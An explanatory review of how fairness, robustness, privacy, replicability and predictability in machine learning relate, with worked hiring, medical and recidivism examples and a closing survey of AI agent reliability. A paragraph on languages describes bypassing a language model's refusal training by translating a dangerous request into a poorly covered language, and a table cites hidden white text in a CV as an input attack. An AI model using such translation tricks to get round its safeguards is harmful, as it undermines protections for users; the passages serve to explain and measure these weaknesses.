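*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) goes further and defines fairness itself as a kind of stability. In its example, a model predicts a positive outcome for 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population rises from 0 to 1, the overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80% to 40%. The largest possible change, 40 percentage points, equals the gap in demographic parity, the criterion that every group should get positive predictions at the same rate. The calculation is the same as in the hospital example, with the rate of positive predictions in place of accuracy.

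Makar and D'Amour, however, find that demographic parity conflicts with robustness. The two results are compatible because they concern the stability of different quantities. If pneumonia is more common among the men at a hospital than among the women, a good model should flag more men, and the share of patients it flags should change when the mix of men and women does. Forcing that share to stay constant would cause missed cases or false alarms. Demographic parity therefore keeps the share of patients flagged stable when the mix changes, but it may make the model's accuracy less stable.

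Taturyan and colleagues tested their method with US survey data on income. They trained models on people in California and applied them to eleven other states with different racial compositions. Models trained with two existing fairness methods made fewer positive predictions in states with more White residents. Their method kept the rate of positive predictions closest to its target in every state, with accuracy similar to or higher than that of the other two. The rate still varied a little, because the states differ in more than racial composition. On an older income dataset, their method lost more accuracy than the others when the parity requirement was strict.

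Some gaps arise without a misleading cue, because the available measurements are less informative for one group. Suppose they divide patients in group A into those with a 5% or 95% chance of having a disease, and patients in group B into those with a 30% or 70% chance. The best possible model always picks the likelier answer, so it is right for 95% of group A and 70% of group B. Its overall accuracy falls as group B's share of patients rises. The model therefore has both a group gap and a robustness loss, and retraining can't remove either. The hospital would need more informative tests for group B.

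Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, conclude from cases like this that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness. They examine six ways groups can differ. The best possible model is guaranteed to satisfy separation in only one of them, when a condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. In Makar and D'Amour's X-rays, sex also changes the image, so the most accurate model for the training mix does not in general satisfy separation. Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about how the groups differ and supplementing the usual comparison with weighted tests that adjust for differences between the groups' patients. If a gap disappears when patients with similar characteristics are compared,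 the mix of patients explains it.

Judging a repair requires similar care. A fairness method may improve accuracy in a new population only because it also corrects the group mix in the training data. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) proposes evaluating that correction separately from any loss in performance from the fairness rule. The result can also depend on whether a model can detect the groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) examines methods that try to remove information about group membership from what an image model learns. Under distribution shift, these methods helped the disadvantaged group, without harming the others, in datasets where a model could easily identify the groups from the images. This fits the account of misleading cues, since a model can use sex or race as a cue only if it can detect it in the image.

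### Treating similar people similarly

Fairness can also concern pairs of people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as a limit on how differently a system may treat two people, *x* and *y*:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person *x*, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The distance d(x, y) is how different persons *x* and *y* are for the purpose of the task. If two job applicants are 0.05 apart and the first has a 70% chance of an interview, the second's chance must be between 65% and 75%.

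Robustness to small input changes has almost the same form as individual fairness. It requires any input within a small distance of *x* to get nearly the same output as *x*. *fAux* (2022), a paper on testing individual fairness, compares the two criteria and calls them nearly identical. Taturyan and colleagues prove that a model satisfies individual fairness, up to a constant factor, exactly when changing any input by a given distance changes its output by no more than a fixed multiple of that distance.

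Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, used this similarity to turn a defence against attacks into a fairness method. The defence, randomised smoothing, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and reports how often each answer comes up. They proved that suitable noise makes any model individually fair under a distance measure chosen from a broad family. On four datasets, the smoothed networks were often about as accurate as the originals. Their guarantee applies the same limit to every input, while the original defence certifies a different safe distance for each one. Too much noise makes a model give everyone the same result, which satisfies individual fairness but makes the model useless for decisions such as hiring.

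Individual fairness and robustness both depend on which inputs count as similar, as Ehyaei (2023) notes in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*. They may require different measures of similarity. An engineer testing a system against attacks might count how many letters have changed in a CV. Changing "licensed" to "unlicensed" is a tiny edit by that measure, but a system that recruits nurses should respond to it. Two equally good nurses may also write CVs with hardly a sentence in common. Individual fairness requires the system to treat them alike, but robustness to small edits doesn't.

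Testing the model can't settle which people count as similar. Dwork and colleagues want the distance between people to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it. In Yeom and Fredrikson's hiring example, a distance of zero between applicants who differ only in race prevents the system from using race directly. The system could still use a postcode that indicates race unless the distance also rules that out. The limit applies to one model at a time, so two equally accurate models could treat the same applicant differently by chance.

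### Bias in a robust system

The strongest counterexample to treating bias as a robustness failure is a model that reproduces prejudice. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at one branch of a company, and 60 in each group are qualified. The managers hire all 60 qualified men, only 40 of the qualified women, and no one who is unqualified. A screening system trained on these decisions learns to reproduce them perfectly. Managers at every other branch have the same prejudice, so the system reproduces their decisions perfectly too.

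The system is 100% accurate for both men and women when judged against the recorded decisions, regardless of each group's share. It also satisfies separation, because everyone a manager hired gets a yes and everyone else gets a no. Worst-group training would have no loss to reduce. But when judged against applicants' real qualifications, the system is 100% accurate for men and 80% for women, because it wrongly rejects 20 of the 100 women.

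Defenders of the identity could reply that the system is not robust at its real task, finding qualified people. If women's share of applicants rises from 10% to 50%, its accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. But the company can detect this drop only if it already knows who is qualified, which its records don't contain. Pfohl and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can detect biased measurement from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. The harm also doesn't depend on any shift, since the system turns away qualified women even when nothing changes.

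Comparing hiring rates would reveal a possible problem, because the system selects 60% of men and 40% of women. The rates alone can't show whether prejudice or a real difference in qualifications explains the gap. To find out, the company would have to reassess some rejected applicants or study how its managers made their decisions. Robustness engineers who test only against the company's records would pass this system, so someone would also need to check whether the records are fair.

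Conversely, a system can lack robustness without being biased. Suppose a screening system correctly assesses 90% of typed CVs and 60% of scanned ones, for younger and older applicants alike. If both groups send scans equally often, the system is equally accurate for both. But if 10% of younger applicants and 70% of older ones send scans, its accuracy is 87% for younger applicants and 69% for older ones. The same fault produces bias only when one group sends scans more often than the other.

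### Languages and dialects

Language models learn from much more text in some languages and dialects than in others, so a speaker of a dialect that is rare in the training data can be in the same position as a patient in group B. Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2016 case study of African-American English on social media among earlier evidence that models with high average accuracy can keep failing on unusual examples. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that understands standard German well and Swiss German badly. Its average performance in Berlin may look excellent even though it works badly for Swiss German speakers there, and the weakness becomes obvious when the company starts selling it in Zurich.

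In this case the bias and the lack of robustness are the same fault, and more Swiss German text in the training data might reduce both. But a model could understand a dialect perfectly and still judge its speakers unfairly. If the people labelling its training examples considered a dialect rude, the model could learn to mark polite messages in that dialect as offensive. It would agree with the labels in every test, as the hiring system agrees with the managers, and more examples labelled the same way would only strengthen the bias.

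Comparing a model's scores across languages also requires tests of equal difficulty. A mistranslated question is a flaw in the test, but it can make a model look worse in Swahili than in English. A model may also do worse on an exam about American law in Swahili because little Swahili text discusses the subject. That is a real gap in what Swahili speakers can get from the model, although it is weak evidence of how well the model handles Swahili in general.

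Safety training can also work unevenly across languages. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model may refuse less reliably in languages that this training covered poorly. People who use those languages then get less protection from harmful answers, which is a form of bias. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by translating a request into one of those languages, so it is also a lack of robustness to attack.

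## How is privacy leakage connected to robustness?

Suppose five employees of a small company earn 30, 32, 35, 38 and 40 thousand pounds a year. The mean and the median are both 35. If the person earning 40 leaves and the company hires a director on 400, the mean jumps to 107 but the median stays at 35. The mean is fragile because a single unusual record can change it by any amount. The mean also reveals that record, since anyone who knows the other four salaries can multiply 107 by five, subtract 135 and get 400.

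The median reveals less about the director. Someone who knows the other four salaries learns only that hers is at least 35. The median also withstands more than one bad record, because changing any two of the original five salaries leaves it somewhere between 30 and 40. In this example, robustness and privacy look like the same property.

However, the median is also a real person's salary, so by publishing 35, the company discloses exactly what the employee in the middle earns. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why robustness does not automatically bring privacy. The first, which the median illustrates, is that a robust method has to resist outliers, but a private one must hide ordinary records too. The second is that robustness guarantees only make sense for reasonably well-behaved data, whereas a privacy guarantee has to hold for any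 data. Suppose three trainees earn 20 and two directors earn 100. The median is 20, but it becomes 100 if a third director replaces one of the trainees, so it depends heavily on one person.

### Differential privacy

To be private in the formal sense, a median needs some added randomness. The standard definition is differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006. An algorithm *A* is differentially private if, for every two datasets *X* and *X′* that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

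Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, to a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so a result that had a 10% chance without Anna's record has at most an 11% chance with it. If ε is 1, the chance can rise to 27%. If ε is 5, the factor is 148, which is hardly any protection. δ (delta) adds a small probability to this limit, which could allow a serious leak. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

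The exact median fails this test for every ε. With three trainees and two directors, the median is 20 with probability 1. After the replacement, that probability is 0, so the inequality would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false.

A common way to meet the definition is to add random noise in proportion to the largest change that one record could cause. One record can change an ordinary mean by any amount, so Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes clipping the data first. Suppose the company counts any salary above 100 as 100. The director then moves the mean only to 47, and no single record can move the mean of five salaries by more than 20. For ε = 1, the typical noise is also about 20, which makes the result useless. But in a company with 5,000 employees, one record can move the clipped mean by only 0.02, or £20, and noise of that size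 is negligible. Clipping limits both how far a false record can move the mean and how much the mean can reveal about a true record.

Although the median is robust, this simple recipe works much worse for it. In the worst case, one record can still move the median by the full 100, however many people the company employs. The recipe has to allow for that case even if the real salaries are nowhere near it. Making a robust statistic private therefore takes a cleverer method.

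### Three kinds of stability

Privacy and robustness both require something to stay nearly the same when something else changes. They can look identical or unrelated, depending on which change a researcher has in mind. Consider again the company that trains a system to screen job applicants:

| What changes | Example | What should stay nearly the same | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training record | The company removes one former applicant's CV and retrains | The probabilities of the possible trained models | Differential privacy |
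| Some training records | Somebody slips ten fake CVs into the archive | The accuracy of the trained model | Robustness to corrupted data |
| The whole training sample | The company retrains on different applicants from the same population | The trained model itself | Replicability |
| An input to the finished model | An applicant hides white text in her CV | The model's decision about that CV | Adversarial robustness |

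Differential privacy and robustness to corrupted data both concern changes to training records, so the four names in the table cover only three kinds of stability. Kamath warns that the two still differ in important ways. Differential privacy mainly concerns a change to one record, while robust methods typically tolerate corruption of a fixed share of the data, such as 5%. Robustness also requires only that the answer stay close to the truth, whereas differential privacy requires the probabilities of all possible answers to stay close to what they were before the change. Individual fairness similarly limits differences in probabilities, but between two people whom a finished system judges.

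### Turning a robust method into a private one

Dwork and Lei noticed the connection in 2009 and used it to develop propose-test-release, which Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) describe in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. The method can turn an accurate robust estimator into an accurate private one. It proposes a limit on how far one record could move the answer, tests privately whether the data are safely within that limit, and releases a noisy answer only if they are. The payroll of trainees and directors would fail the test, but an ordinary payroll would pass. However, Asi and colleagues calculate that the method's error is larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε, or tenfold when ε is 0.1.

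Asi and colleagues found a better conversion, and Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) found it independently in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*. It scores every possible answer by the number of records someone would have to change to make the robust estimator give that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score / 2), so answers that would require many changes are unlikely.

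For the salaries 30, 32, 35, 38 and 40, the median is already 35, so 35 scores 0. Changing one record can move the median to any value from 32 to 38, and changing two can move it to any value from 30 to 40. Every other answer requires three changes. This selection is private because altering one person's record changes each score by at most 1. Each weight, and the sum of the weights, then changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no probability changes by a factor of more than e^ε.

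The method works poorly with only five people. If ε is 1 and the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 100, it picks a number between 30 and 40 only about 23% of the time. Each of the other 90 answers is unlikely, but there are many of them. In a company with thousands of employees, moving the median outside that range might require changing 500 records, and the chance of such an answer would be practically zero. Robustness helps because a robust estimator gives bad answers high scores. Under the plain mean, changing a single record can produce any answer, so nearly every answer scores 1 and the random choice is close to worthless.

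The example also shows why the theorem has conditions. If the company allowed answers up to 10,000, the chance of getting one between 30 and 40 would fall below 0.3%. Asi and colleagues therefore assume a limited range of answers, *R*, and their estimator has to withstand the corruption of roughly

d × log(R) / ε

records, where *d* is how many numbers it estimates. Leaving constants aside, estimating one number with *R* = 100 and ε = 0.1 requires robustness to about 46 corrupted records. Estimating fifty numbers requires robustness to about 2,300.

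Hopkins and colleagues can drop the limit on the range if the estimator behaves well on every dataset, even badly behaved ones, but then they get only the weaker guarantee with δ above zero. Their general conversion may also take far too long to compute, though they found fast versions for some important problems, such as estimating the mean of many normally distributed quantities. They claim an equivalence only for "nice enough" estimation problems. For other problems, applying this conversion to the best robust estimator does not necessarily produce the best private one.

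### Is a private method also robust?

The implication from privacy to robustness is easier to derive. If changing one record multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, changing *k* records multiplies it by at most e^(kε). Suppose a private method with ε = 0.1 has a 1% chance of a badly wrong answer on clean data. With ten corrupted records, that chance is at most 2.7%. With 500, the bound is e^50 times 1%, which is far above 100% and therefore guarantees nothing. In a dataset of 10,000 records, the method is thus guaranteed to be robust to corruption of only about 0.1% of the data, much less than robust statistics usually aims for.

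Asi and colleagues report that Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) noticed a way around this. If the private method almost never fails on clean data, its failure probability can be multiplied by a much larger factor and still be small. For example, multiplying a failure probability of 10⁻²⁴ by e^50 gives only about 0.5%. Private methods with such tiny failure probabilities exist in theory, but according to Hopkins and colleagues, most fast private methods didn't have this property when they wrote.

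Asi and colleagues combine the two directions to show that, for problems with only a few unknown numbers, the smallest achievable error is essentially the same under ε-differential privacy as when somebody can corrupt about 1/ε records. Their proof assumes that the unknown quantity lies in a limited range, that ε is not extremely small for the size of the dataset, and that the problem has some error to begin with. With *d* unknown numbers, the two errors can differ by a factor of about *d*.

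Researchers still use the connection in both directions. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) converts robust algorithms into private ones to build new methods, and converts private algorithms into robust ones to prove that some private estimation would take too much computation. Kamath describes a single fast method that is both private and robust, with nearly the smallest possible error. It splits the data into groups, averages each group, and privately looks for a value in the middle of those averages. A single record, whether forged or real but unusual, can distort only its own group's average, so it has little influence on the result.

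These results are strong evidence that leakage and fragility to corrupted data can both come from depending too much on individual records. But they apply to estimating means and similar quantities. A neural network may have ten million adjustable numbers, and for *d* that large, the formula above requires robustness to corrupting more records than most companies have. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees the connection in large networks, though it may still exist.

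### Replicability

A company might also want to know whether its system would have come out the same if different people had happened to apply. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, study a strict version of this requirement. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if

Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from the same population and *r* stands for the algorithm's random choices, which are the same in both runs. The two outputs have to be identical, not just similar.

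Two analysts with different samples are more likely to get the same answer if they share their random choices. Suppose two samples of employees give mean salaries of 34.8 and 35.1. If both analysts round to the nearest point on a grid with points 10 apart, and use the same randomly chosen starting point for the grid, they get different answers only when a boundary between grid cells falls between 34.8 and 35.1. The chance of that is 0.3/10, or 3%.

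Bun and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of statistical problems, replicable algorithms can be converted into differentially private ones and vice versa. To make a replicable algorithm private, they run it on several separate samples with the same random choices. Most runs give the same answer, and one person's record can affect only one run, so they can publish the most common answer privately. The reverse conversion requires a finite number of possible outputs and much more data. An algorithm that needs 1,000 records to be private might need on the order of a million to be replicable.

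For some problems, replicable methods unavoidably need more data than private ones. To estimate 10,000 separate percentages, a private method needs about 100 records and a replicable one about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one can also be impossible to do in a reasonable time. Bun and colleagues give the example of a dataset that contains many different encryptions of the same secret bit, 0 or 1. The task is to produce any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can pick one of the encryptions and scramble it into a new encryption of the same bit. A replicable algorithm would have to output the same encryption every time, one for 0 and another for 1. Anyone could then decode a secret bit by checking which of the two came out, so a fast replicable algorithm would break the encryption.

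Replicability is closer in purpose to predictability than to privacy, since it lets people know what a second training run would produce. Its link to privacy is therefore a surprising overlap between risks that most organisations would give to different teams. However, replicability only covers new samples from the same population. Bun and colleagues leave open how well it holds under distribution shift, so a replicable screening system could still change a lot when a company starts recruiting in another country.

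### When privacy and robustness compete

Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* that learning a model that is both private and robust can require far more data than learning one with either property alone. This seems to contradict the points above. They study a simple classifier that draws a flat boundary through a space of *d* features and answers yes on one side and no on the other. To be robust, it must give the right answer even after an attacker moves an input by a distance of almost γ (gamma).

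With constants and logarithms left out, their results look like this for 10,000 features and γ = 0.1:

| Requirement | Formula | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust only | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Private only | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Robust and private, with a small δ | √d/γ | 1,000 |
| Robust and pure differentially private | d | 10,000 |

The figure of 1,000 applies to methods that must output a flat boundary, while the 10,000 holds for any kind of classifier.

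The proof for pure differential privacy uses the fact that a space with many features contains an enormous number of directions nearly at right angles to one another. Ghazi and colleagues build a small classification problem around each direction, so that no classifier can solve two of them robustly. Without the robustness requirement, one boundary could solve many of the problems, because the points would only have to fall on the correct side. Suppose a private algorithm trains on *n* examples from one problem. Swapping all *n* for examples from another problem can change any probability by a factor of at most e^(nε), so the algorithm must have at least about an e^(−nε) chance of robustly solving each problem it wasn't trained on. Because no classifier robustly solves two problems, these chances can't add up to more than 1. With so many problems, that requires *n* to be at least roughly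 d/ε.

These results don't contradict each other, because they concern changes to different data. For Hopkins and for Asi and their colleagues, both privacy and robustness concern changes to the training records. For Ghazi and colleagues, privacy concerns the training records, but robustness concerns the inputs that the finished model receives. A method can easily have privacy without this second kind of robustness, or the reverse. For example, a screening system could store every old CV and give each new applicant the decision made on the most similar one. If the old CVs are all very different from one another, small edits to a new CV won't change its nearest match, so the system is robust to those edits, but it isn't private because it stores every old CV in full.

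Guaranteeing both privacy and robustness is harder, but possible. Ghazi and colleagues trained classifiers with both guarantees on two collections of handwritten digits and got reasonable performance. Their models resisted attacks better than neural networks that they trained with a standard privacy method. But a company that assigns privacy and robustness to separate teams should expect the teams to compete for the same limited data. Defences that change training can also weaken privacy directly. Duddu and colleagues cite experiments in which training against attacks made it easier to find out whose records a model had learned from.

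### Memorisation

Memorisation gives the connection a more practical form. Duddu and colleagues measure how strongly a classifier has memorised a record by comparing models trained with and without it:

memorisation = Pr[correct on the record | trained with it] − Pr[correct on the record | trained without it].

Suppose a typical applicant for an accounting job studied accounting. A screening model judges her CV as the managers did 97% of the time if it trained on her record and 96% of the time if it didn't, so her memorisation score is 0.01. The score is low because the model can learn the same pattern from hundreds of similar CVs. Another applicant is a former monk who retrained as an accountant. The model judges him as the managers did 95% of the time if it trained on his record but only 20% of the time otherwise. His score is 0.75 because the model could not have learned how to judge him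 from anything else in the data.

Models memorise outliers, mislabelled records and members of rare categories most. Memorised records have more influence on a model's visible behaviour, for example by making its answers unusually confident, which can help an attacker work out that a person was in the training data. The fact that someone is in the data can itself be sensitive, as when the data come from a dating app or from patients with a particular illness.

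Members of minorities may therefore face more leakage than other people, and an average can hide this. If attackers can identify 1% of 950 majority applicants and 20% of 50 minority applicants, the overall rate is just under 2%. Unequal leakage is both a privacy problem and a form of bias, because one group gets worse protection.

This argument has a gap, because the rare categories that Duddu and colleagues discuss are categories of answers, not groups of people, and belonging to a minority doesn't by itself make a record unusual to a model. If a hiring system receives no information related to religion, a Jewish accountant's CV may be as typical as anyone else's, while the monk could belong to the majority in every respect that the law protects. To find out whether a particular system exposes minorities more, auditors have to measure leakage separately for each group.

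Memorisation also links leakage to poor robustness. The bird classifier that memorised the few waterbirds on land in its training data did badly on new ones, and a model that memorises unusual people in the same way also risks leaking their records. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that memorisation and overfitting (performing better on training data than on new data) explain many of defences' side effects. Some memorisation is still useful, because a model may need to remember a rare case to handle the next similar one correctly.

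Language models can memorise passages and repeat them word for word without much overfitting, that is, while performing almost as well on new text as on their training data, on average. A developer who checks only average performance would miss this. Repetition is more likely when the training data contains duplicates and when the model is large, so rarity alone doesn't explain what these models memorise. For example, someone's home address may appear on only one web page, but the training data may include forty copies of that page.

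Duplicates also weaken differential privacy if it protects one record at a time. When ε is 0.1 per record, forty records containing the same address can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^4, or about 55, instead of 1.11. Developers can instead make the guarantee cover all of one person's records together, which Bun and colleagues call user-level privacy. That usually requires more data, and developers have to know which records concern the same person, which can be very difficult for text from the web.

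### Privacy harm from a system that works

All the connections so far involve a system that depends too much on its training records, but many privacy harms don't involve that fault. Suppose a warehouse installs cameras that recognise its 2,000 workers and record where each one goes, including how often they visit the toilet and whom they talk to at lunch. If the system fails in dim light or when workers wear masks, it has a robustness problem, and its records have gaps. An engineer who fixes this problem also makes the surveillance more complete.

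Leaving the system unreliable wouldn't protect the workers, because it might confuse two of them, and one could be blamed for the other's absence. But even if the cameras never make a mistake and the company stores the recordings securely, the workers have lost control over what their employer knows about them. The remedy is to collect less data, keep it for a shorter time, or not install the cameras, and testing the model's performance wouldn't reveal the need for any of these.

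Differential privacy doesn't address this harm. The company could train the recognition model with a very small ε, so that it reveals almost nothing about the people in its training photographs. The cameras would still track every worker in the warehouse, because the system is designed to identify individuals.

The same is true of inference, as when a system works out from a gap in a CV that an applicant has been ill. A model can learn the link between gaps and illness from thousands of old records without depending much on any one of them, so its training can satisfy differential privacy. It can still reveal the illness of an applicant who was not in the training data. The better the model generalises to new people, the more often it will reveal facts they chose not to mention.

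Models can also reveal information that a whole community would rather keep private. Duddu and colleagues describe attacks that use a model to discover overall properties of its training data, such as which districts have many minority residents. They note that a company could use this information to deny services to those districts. Differential privacy doesn't hide such facts about large groups, because it is designed to hide each individual's contribution to the data. Researchers have proposed definitions of privacy for such facts in database queries, but Duddu and colleagues say that adapting them to machine learning is an open problem.

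## Can unpredictability itself harm the people affected?

Suppose the company that screens job applicants trains its model ten times on the same set of past CVs. It changes only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the CVs. Each model assesses 85% of new applicants correctly, so the company has no reason to prefer one and installs the third. Five of the ten models would accept Maria, a new applicant, but the third rejects her.

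Researchers call such a training process underspecified because the data and the training goal don't determine which of several equally good models it will produce. Model multiplicity means that equally good models exist that behave differently. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) traces it to the choices developers make. A developer might choose a simple model so that recruiters can understand it, default settings because they are widely used, and a seed for no reason. Most choices, though, mix intention, convention and chance.

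To measure how much the models disagree about Maria, draw two of the ten at random. There are 45 possible pairs. In ten of them both models accept her and in another ten both reject her, so the two agree with probability 20/45, or about 0.44. If nine models accept another applicant, Ben, 36 of the 45 pairs agree about him, or 0.8. In general, if B₁ models say yes and B₀ say no, out of B in total,

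self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With very many models the lowest possible value is 0.5, because two coin tosses match half the time.

For large numbers, self-consistency is a rescaled version of the outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measure, except that it compares different models rather than repeated runs of one system. Each of the ten screening models may be perfectly consistent by their measure. The company could run the third model on Maria's CV a thousand times and get a thousand rejections without learning that the result depended on the seed.

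### How often does chance decide?

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) set aside some people for testing, trained 101 models on different random samples of the remaining records, and compared the models' predictions for the test group. They repeated this with nine other divisions of the data. On COMPAS, a much-studied American dataset for predicting reoffending, about half of the people had a self-consistency (the chance that two of the models agree about a person) below 0.7 when the models were random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so the prediction was effectively a coin toss. Average error rates were nevertheless fairly close across racial groups, so an ordinary fairness test would not have revealed the problem.

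The same experiments cast doubt on many reports of unfairness. For a simpler type of model trained on COMPAS, the rate of false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) averaged 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people. But individual models had very different error rates, so a researcher who trained only a few could have reported a large gap or almost none. Cooper and colleagues also tested credit, income and mortgage data, including one set of 576,978 mortgage records. Once they accounted for this variation, they found nearly equal error rates for the groups in almost every task. They conclude that much of the unfairness in benchmark studies comes from judging a few models that happened to treat the groups unequally.

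This is a good reason to distrust a fairness result from a single training run, but it doesn't excuse a company whose installed model has a large gap. Applicants are affected only by the installed model, so it doesn't help them that the gap would have averaged out across a hundred others.

A company could instead use all the models and let them vote. Cooper and colleagues tested such a system, which gave no answer when self-consistency fell below 0.75. On an older income dataset, a typical single model was wrong about 17% of people. The voting system was wrong about only 8% of the people it judged, and it would have been wrong about close to 40% of those it declined to judge. Declining avoided many errors, but somebody still has to decide about those people. If the company passes them to a prejudiced manager, the fairness score for the remaining applicants will not reflect the manager's prejudice.

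Models with similar accuracy can still agree about most people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they built simple scoring models that add up points, and kept 78 with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups. For a person released in 2019, two of these models drawn at random agreed 91% of the time, even though the models gave very different weights to the same facts.

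Accuracy alone did not guarantee that the models would agree. By Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models that are each wrong about 30% of people could agree only 57% of the time if their errors fell on different people. The Catalan models' errors mostly overlapped. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people, so average agreement about the rest was only about 0.7. Most of the people they disagreed about had scores close to the cut-off.

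The Catalan and American results are compatible. Singh and Castillo used one training set for all their models and required that a worse record never lower a person's score, which ruled out many models. Cooper and colleagues changed the data each time and imposed no such rule. Singh and Castillo also labelled people by whether they returned to prison for a new crime, whereas COMPAS uses re-arrests, and arrest rates often differ between groups. A model can match such labels equally well for everyone and still be biased, like the hiring system that reproduced its managers' prejudice.

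### Is an arbitrary decision wrong in itself?

People who think unpredictability itself can cause harm compare an arbitrary model to a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin. Ganesh and colleagues use this comparison for domains such as law and medicine, where a person often gets one important decision with no equivalent alternative. The developer in effect tossed the coin when choosing the random seed. If an inmate asks why the system rated him dangerous, an honest answer would have to mention that an equally good model rated him safe.

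Arbitrariness can also waste people's efforts. Suppose Maria learns from the screening system that it would accept her with one more year of experience. She works for that year, but by then the company has retrained the model with a new seed, and the new model rejects her. Ganesh and colleagues report that advice that works for one good model often fails for another. Maria's effort was wasted because she could not predict the system, and this could happen to her whatever group she belongs to.

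Creel and Hellman (2022), whose argument Ganesh and colleagues summarise, hold that arbitrariness in hiring is neither a legal nor a moral problem by itself. They worry more about many employers making the same decision. Suppose Maria applies to ten companies and each uses its own model, with an independent 50% chance of accepting her. The chance that all ten reject her is about 0.1%. If they all buy the same model, her average chance at each company is still 50%, but the chance that all ten reject her rises to 50%, which could shut her out of the whole industry.

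A second argument for this answer is that any model with 85% accuracy misjudges 15% of applicants, and the seed only affects which ones. Removing chance without improving accuracy would spare Maria and harm someone else. The best reply is that the company can identify uncertain cases by looking at where models disagree. If it could cheaply train several models and send the disputed CVs to a recruiter but doesn't, it has been careless with those applicants.

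How to resolve the uncertainty depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Singh and Castillo propose giving every inmate the lowest score from any of the 78 models, by analogy with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. For people released in 2019, this policy wrongly classed 27.8% of those who did not reoffend as likely to, compared with 43.0% for Singh and Castillo's basic scoring models. It also missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, up from 17.0%. An employer with three vacancies could not copy the policy, because it can't hire every applicant who gets a good score from at least one model.

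Both sides can agree that arbitrariness is wrong when it affects one group more than others. It is then a form of bias as well as unpredictability. Ganesh and colleagues expect it to affect underrepresented groups most, because the data contain less information about them. But Cooper and colleagues rarely found a difference between groups, and in their clearest example, the income dataset, predictions were more arbitrary for men. An auditor therefore has to measure arbitrariness by group instead of assuming which group it affects most. Privacy protection can also affect arbitrariness, since research that Ganesh and colleagues cite finds that differential privacy tends to increase disagreement among models.

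### Agents that give a different answer each time

Even a single installed AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can treat the same case differently each time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. A customer who is entitled to the refund would then depend on luck to get it.

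The researchers divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve scores. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, contains 165 general tasks, such as finding facts online and reading spreadsheets. The second contains the 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench that remained after earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50.

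| Dimension | How Rabanser and colleagues tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs | Low for outcomes; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | High for tool failures and new formats; uneven for rewording |
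| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Better calibration in recent models; discrimination between successes and failures improved only on airline tasks |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the damage | Fewer violations in recent models; most were not severe |

Their overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Accuracy rose steadily across the two years of models, while overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Both sets of tasks cover a narrow range of work, and the researchers used only one software setup for each, so results might differ with another setup.

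Some of the inconsistency is unrelated to the customer or the request. Where possible, Rabanser and colleagues switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words. The remaining variation comes from causes such as tiny rounding differences and the number of other requests the server is handling, so a refund could depend on how busy the server is.

### Are the four dimensions independent of one another?

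Rabanser and colleagues call all four dimensions independent of raw capability, meaning that a very capable agent can be unreliable and a weaker one can be reliable within its limits. They accept that consistency isn't independent at perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is always consistent. Under their formula, high but imperfect accuracy also guarantees some consistency. For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of runs can't have an outcome consistency below (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

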